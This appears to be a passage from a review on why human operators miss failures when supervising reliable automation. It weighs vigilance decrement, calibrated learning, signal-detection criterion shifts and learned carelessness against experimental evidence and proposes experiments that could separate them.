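If attention fades during a watch, people should miss more failures late in a session than early. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested this with automation that failed only once in 30 minutes. About half of the people doing all three MATB tasks detected the failure, and more of them did so when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. A single failure is closer to real supervision than the seven failures every ten minutes that some people faced in the 1993 experiment, and it left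 no earlier failure in the session for people to learn from.

The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, which Norman Mackworth reported in 1948 after having people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. Molloy and Parasuraman gave another group a simple visual vigilance task with no automation to trust, and that group's performance declined in the same way.

A calibrated learner could show the same decline. Suppose a person starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one failure in ten minutes. After five uneventful minutes they expect one failure every 15 minutes, and after 25 uneventful minutes, one every 35. Under the rule for brief faults and random looks, the optimal share of faults to miss is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If the optimal share is 30% after five minutes, it is 70% after 25. The person's detection rate would then fall from 70% to 30%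 in 20 minutes, even without fatigue.

Another group in the experiment watched only the gauges, and detected the failure equally well early and late. This fits the calibrated learner, who gives up nothing by looking when there is no other work. It fits a simple fatigue account less well, because half an hour of watching gauges should then have caused some decline. But the people doing the simple vigilance task had no other work either, and their performance did decline. Perhaps that task was so dull that looking carefully became a burden. Neither account explains all three groups without an extra assumption of this kind.

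Experimenters could separate learning from fatigue by announcing that exactly one failure will occur, at a random moment in the half-hour. Until it happens, its chance of happening in the next minute rises from 1 in 30 at the start to 1 in 5 after 25 minutes. A calibrated person should therefore look more and more often, while a tiring person would still get worse.

In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible because the brain's control of attention fluctuates however motivated or expert the person is. They cite studies in which lifeguards became markedly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, whatever their experience. If they are right, a fair standard has to allow for some lapses, but their argument doesn't establish how many. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who watched only the gauges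 caught nearly every malfunction, so unavoidable lapses are unlikely to explain why people who also had other tasks missed two in three.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

Someone may report fewer failures over time because they have become worse at telling a failure from normal variation, or because they now want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Each look gives some evidence of failure, such as how far a pointer seems to be from the middle of its scale. This evidence varies from look to look even when nothing is wrong. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence with and without a failure, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence the person requires before reporting a failure.

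A rational person sets the criterion according to how common failures are and what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a failure is present on a given look, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. If the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both cases, the best criterion, measured from the no-failure average, is

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)F/(pM)]/d′

The table applies this to a person with a sensitivity of 2, for whom misses and false alarms are equally costly.

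| Looks on which a failure is present | Best criterion | Failures reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

When a failure is present on only 2% of looks, this person is right to dismiss most of the failures they look at, even though their eyesight and attention are as good as before. The best criterion falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms. If failures are present on 10% of looks and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 1.0, and the person should report 84% of failures.

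A stricter criterion doesn't explain the AutoCAMS students' errors very well, because the readings they opened clearly contradicted the aid. It could explain more in the MATB, where a person might mistake a shifted pointer for one that was only wandering.

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains why decades of vigilance experiments have not settled the question. Lower sensitivity typically reduces correct reports and increases false alarms, while a stricter criterion reduces both. But most vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms to begin with, so researchers can't tell whether the number has fallen.

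This can make a criterion shift look like lost sensitivity. Suppose a person's sensitivity stays at 3 while their criterion rises from 2.5 to 3. They report 69% of failures at first and 50% later. With 200 failure-free looks in each period, we would expect about one false alarm in the first period and probably none in the second, though seeing none in either would not be surprising. A common way to handle a zero is to count it as half a false alarm. A researcher who did this in both periods would wrongly estimate that sensitivity had fallen from 3.3 to 2.8.

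Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, avoided much of this problem by requiring an answer on every trial. People saw a stream of images and judged whether each stayed on the screen for a short time (1.64 seconds) or a long time (2.04 seconds). One image in ten was long. Over time, people correctly identified fewer long images but also mistook fewer short images for long ones. Their criterion for answering "long" rose, and their sensitivity did not change significantly. They also left more trials unanswered, but this did not cause the shift in criterion.

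The result is consistent with a small loss of sensitivity, but even at the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval, that loss would have lowered detection less than half as much as the criterion shift did. This is good evidence that detection can fall during a watch without much loss of sensitivity. It is less clear whether detection usually falls this way, because judging how long an image lasts is quite different from supervising a machine.

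The case for a real loss of sensitivity is also substantial. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) defended it in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* against Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who had argued that many reported losses were really criterion shifts. They cite a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, which found large and consistent declines in sensitivity. They also point out that a shortage of false alarms distorts estimates of both sensitivity and the criterion, so the shortage isn't a reason to dismiss only one of them.

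Fraulini and colleagues also cite blood flow to the brain, which slows during a watch and slows more in tasks that require people to hold a standard in memory. They take this as a sign that mental resources are running out. It may be, but we might see the same slowing in someone who had decided the task no longer deserved much effort.

Even a pure criterion shift is rational only if it moves people closer to the best criterion. A person who begins the image task expecting half the images to be long should become stricter as they learn that only a tenth are, and then stop shifting. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe an earlier version of the task in which detection falls within about three minutes and experimenters can produce the fall several times in one session. People shouldn't need to relearn every few minutes how rare long images are. If the repeated falls are also criterion shifts, they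 look more like waning effort than calibration.

People may also adjust their criterion to experience while ignoring how serious each kind of error is. Fraulini and colleagues discuss probability matching, in which people try to report failures about as often as they believe failures occur. If sensitivity is 2 and a failure is present on one look in ten, such a person reports a failure on 10% of looks. The best rate is 6% if misses and false alarms are equally serious, and 23% if a miss is nine times as serious. Changing the payoffs would therefore distinguish a person who matches probabilities from one who minimises expected loss.

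### Learning to do nothing

People could also learn to neglect automation without getting tired or working out how useful it is to check it. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) built a computer model of this kind of learning in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A connectionist model is a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Their model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effect of constant or varying reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator.

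Such a network could become complacent because the connections that favour doing nothing grow stronger when the operator repeatedly sees the gauges without having to act. When a rare failure then produces a display much like the usual one, the operator does nothing out of habit. A spell of manual control weakens the habit by making the operator respond to malfunctions again. Nothing in this process represents the harm a missed failure would do, so the resulting behaviour could be close to the optimum or far from it.

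Reproducing four known results supports a model only moderately, particularly when other accounts can explain most of them. The most informative result may be the benefit of returning control to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that temporary returns to manual control improved monitoring, whether a model or the person's own performance determined their timing. During manual control, people can learn how often the gauges malfunction, but not how often the automation misses a malfunction. A calibrated learner who already knew how often the gauges malfunction would have little reason to look more afterwards. The improvement fits a weakened habit better, although the change of activity might also have refreshed people's attention.

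*Learned carelessness* is a more specific idea, which Manzey and colleagues take from work by Luedtke and Moebus. When an aid gives good advice, its user trusts it more and checks it less. Nothing bad happens, which rewards the user for checking less, so they check even less. This continues until a failure interrupts it.

A calibrated learner also checks less as evidence of reliability accumulates, but doesn't count a skipped check as evidence. A careless learner feels rewarded whenever skipping a check does no visible harm, even if that check would have revealed a malfunction.

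The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested whether carelessness builds up. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each group accepted that final diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
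|---|---|---|
| No wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A longer run of good advice made no significant difference, and among students who had never seen the aid fail, the trend was the opposite of what learned carelessness would predict. In the groups with the longer run, students without an early failure opened 92% of the necessary readings and those with one opened 97%, and neither figure changed significantly over two hours. Trust, however, dropped sharply after the early failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. So a user can regain trust in an aid and still check it as carefully as before.

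These results don't fit a calibrated learner easily either. Someone who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would put the chance of a wrong diagnosis at 14% after five correct ones and at 4.5% after 20. Steady checking would be right only if a check was still worth the effort at 4.5%. Both learning accounts may fit behavior better over longer periods, since an operator who has used the same aid for five years has had far more opportunity to become careless than a student in an afternoon.

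### Telling the accounts apart

All of these accounts can explain why people miss more failures under reliable automation than under manual control, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes the task. In the table, each change is large enough to alter the best policy, and anyone paying attention can easily recognise the failures.

| Change | Calibrated monitor | Fading attention | Habit or learned carelessness |
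|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a failure becomes much more costly | Looks more at once | May try harder, but still declines during the watch | Changes little until a costly miss comes to light |
| The person learns that failures have become more common | Looks more at once | Still declines during the watch | Changes little until failures come to light |
| Time passes at a failure rate the person already knows | No decline | Declines, and recovers after a rest | Declines while neglect seems harmless, and a rest doesn't help |
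| The display forces the person to look at the gauges | Rarely misses a failure | Still misses failures, especially late in the watch | Still misses failures until one comes to light |

The evidence on payoffs is mixed. Fleetwood's participants looked longer at dials that earned them more points, as a calibrated monitor would. Clegg and Vieane's instructions to be more or less attentive made comparatively little difference, but instructions are a weaker test because they don't change what a person gains or loses.

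The students in the alarm experiment by Onnasch and colleagues looked less when their alarm missed fewer malfunctions. But they had half an hour to learn the alarm's miss rate by experience, so a habit could have produced the same adjustment. A better test would announce a change in reliability and measure looking before the next failure. An immediate change in looking would favour calibration, while a change only after people had met more failures would favour habit.

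Forced looking has so far produced the clearest evidence against explanations based only on looking rates. Duley's participants had the gauges in front of them, and some of the AutoCAMS students opened every reading, yet both groups missed failures. A person may also monitor rationally in one respect and poorly in another, for example by looking at a sensible rate but failing to take in what they see. An experimenter who changes only one part of the task could easily mistake such a person for a purely rational or purely inattentive monitor.

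A stricter version of forced looking would require people to type in each gauge's reading before they could return to tracking. A person who typed the wrong value would have looked without taking in the reading. A person who typed an abnormal value correctly and still reported no failure would have noticed the evidence and discounted it, perhaps because their criterion for reporting a failure was too strict or they trusted the automation more than the gauge.
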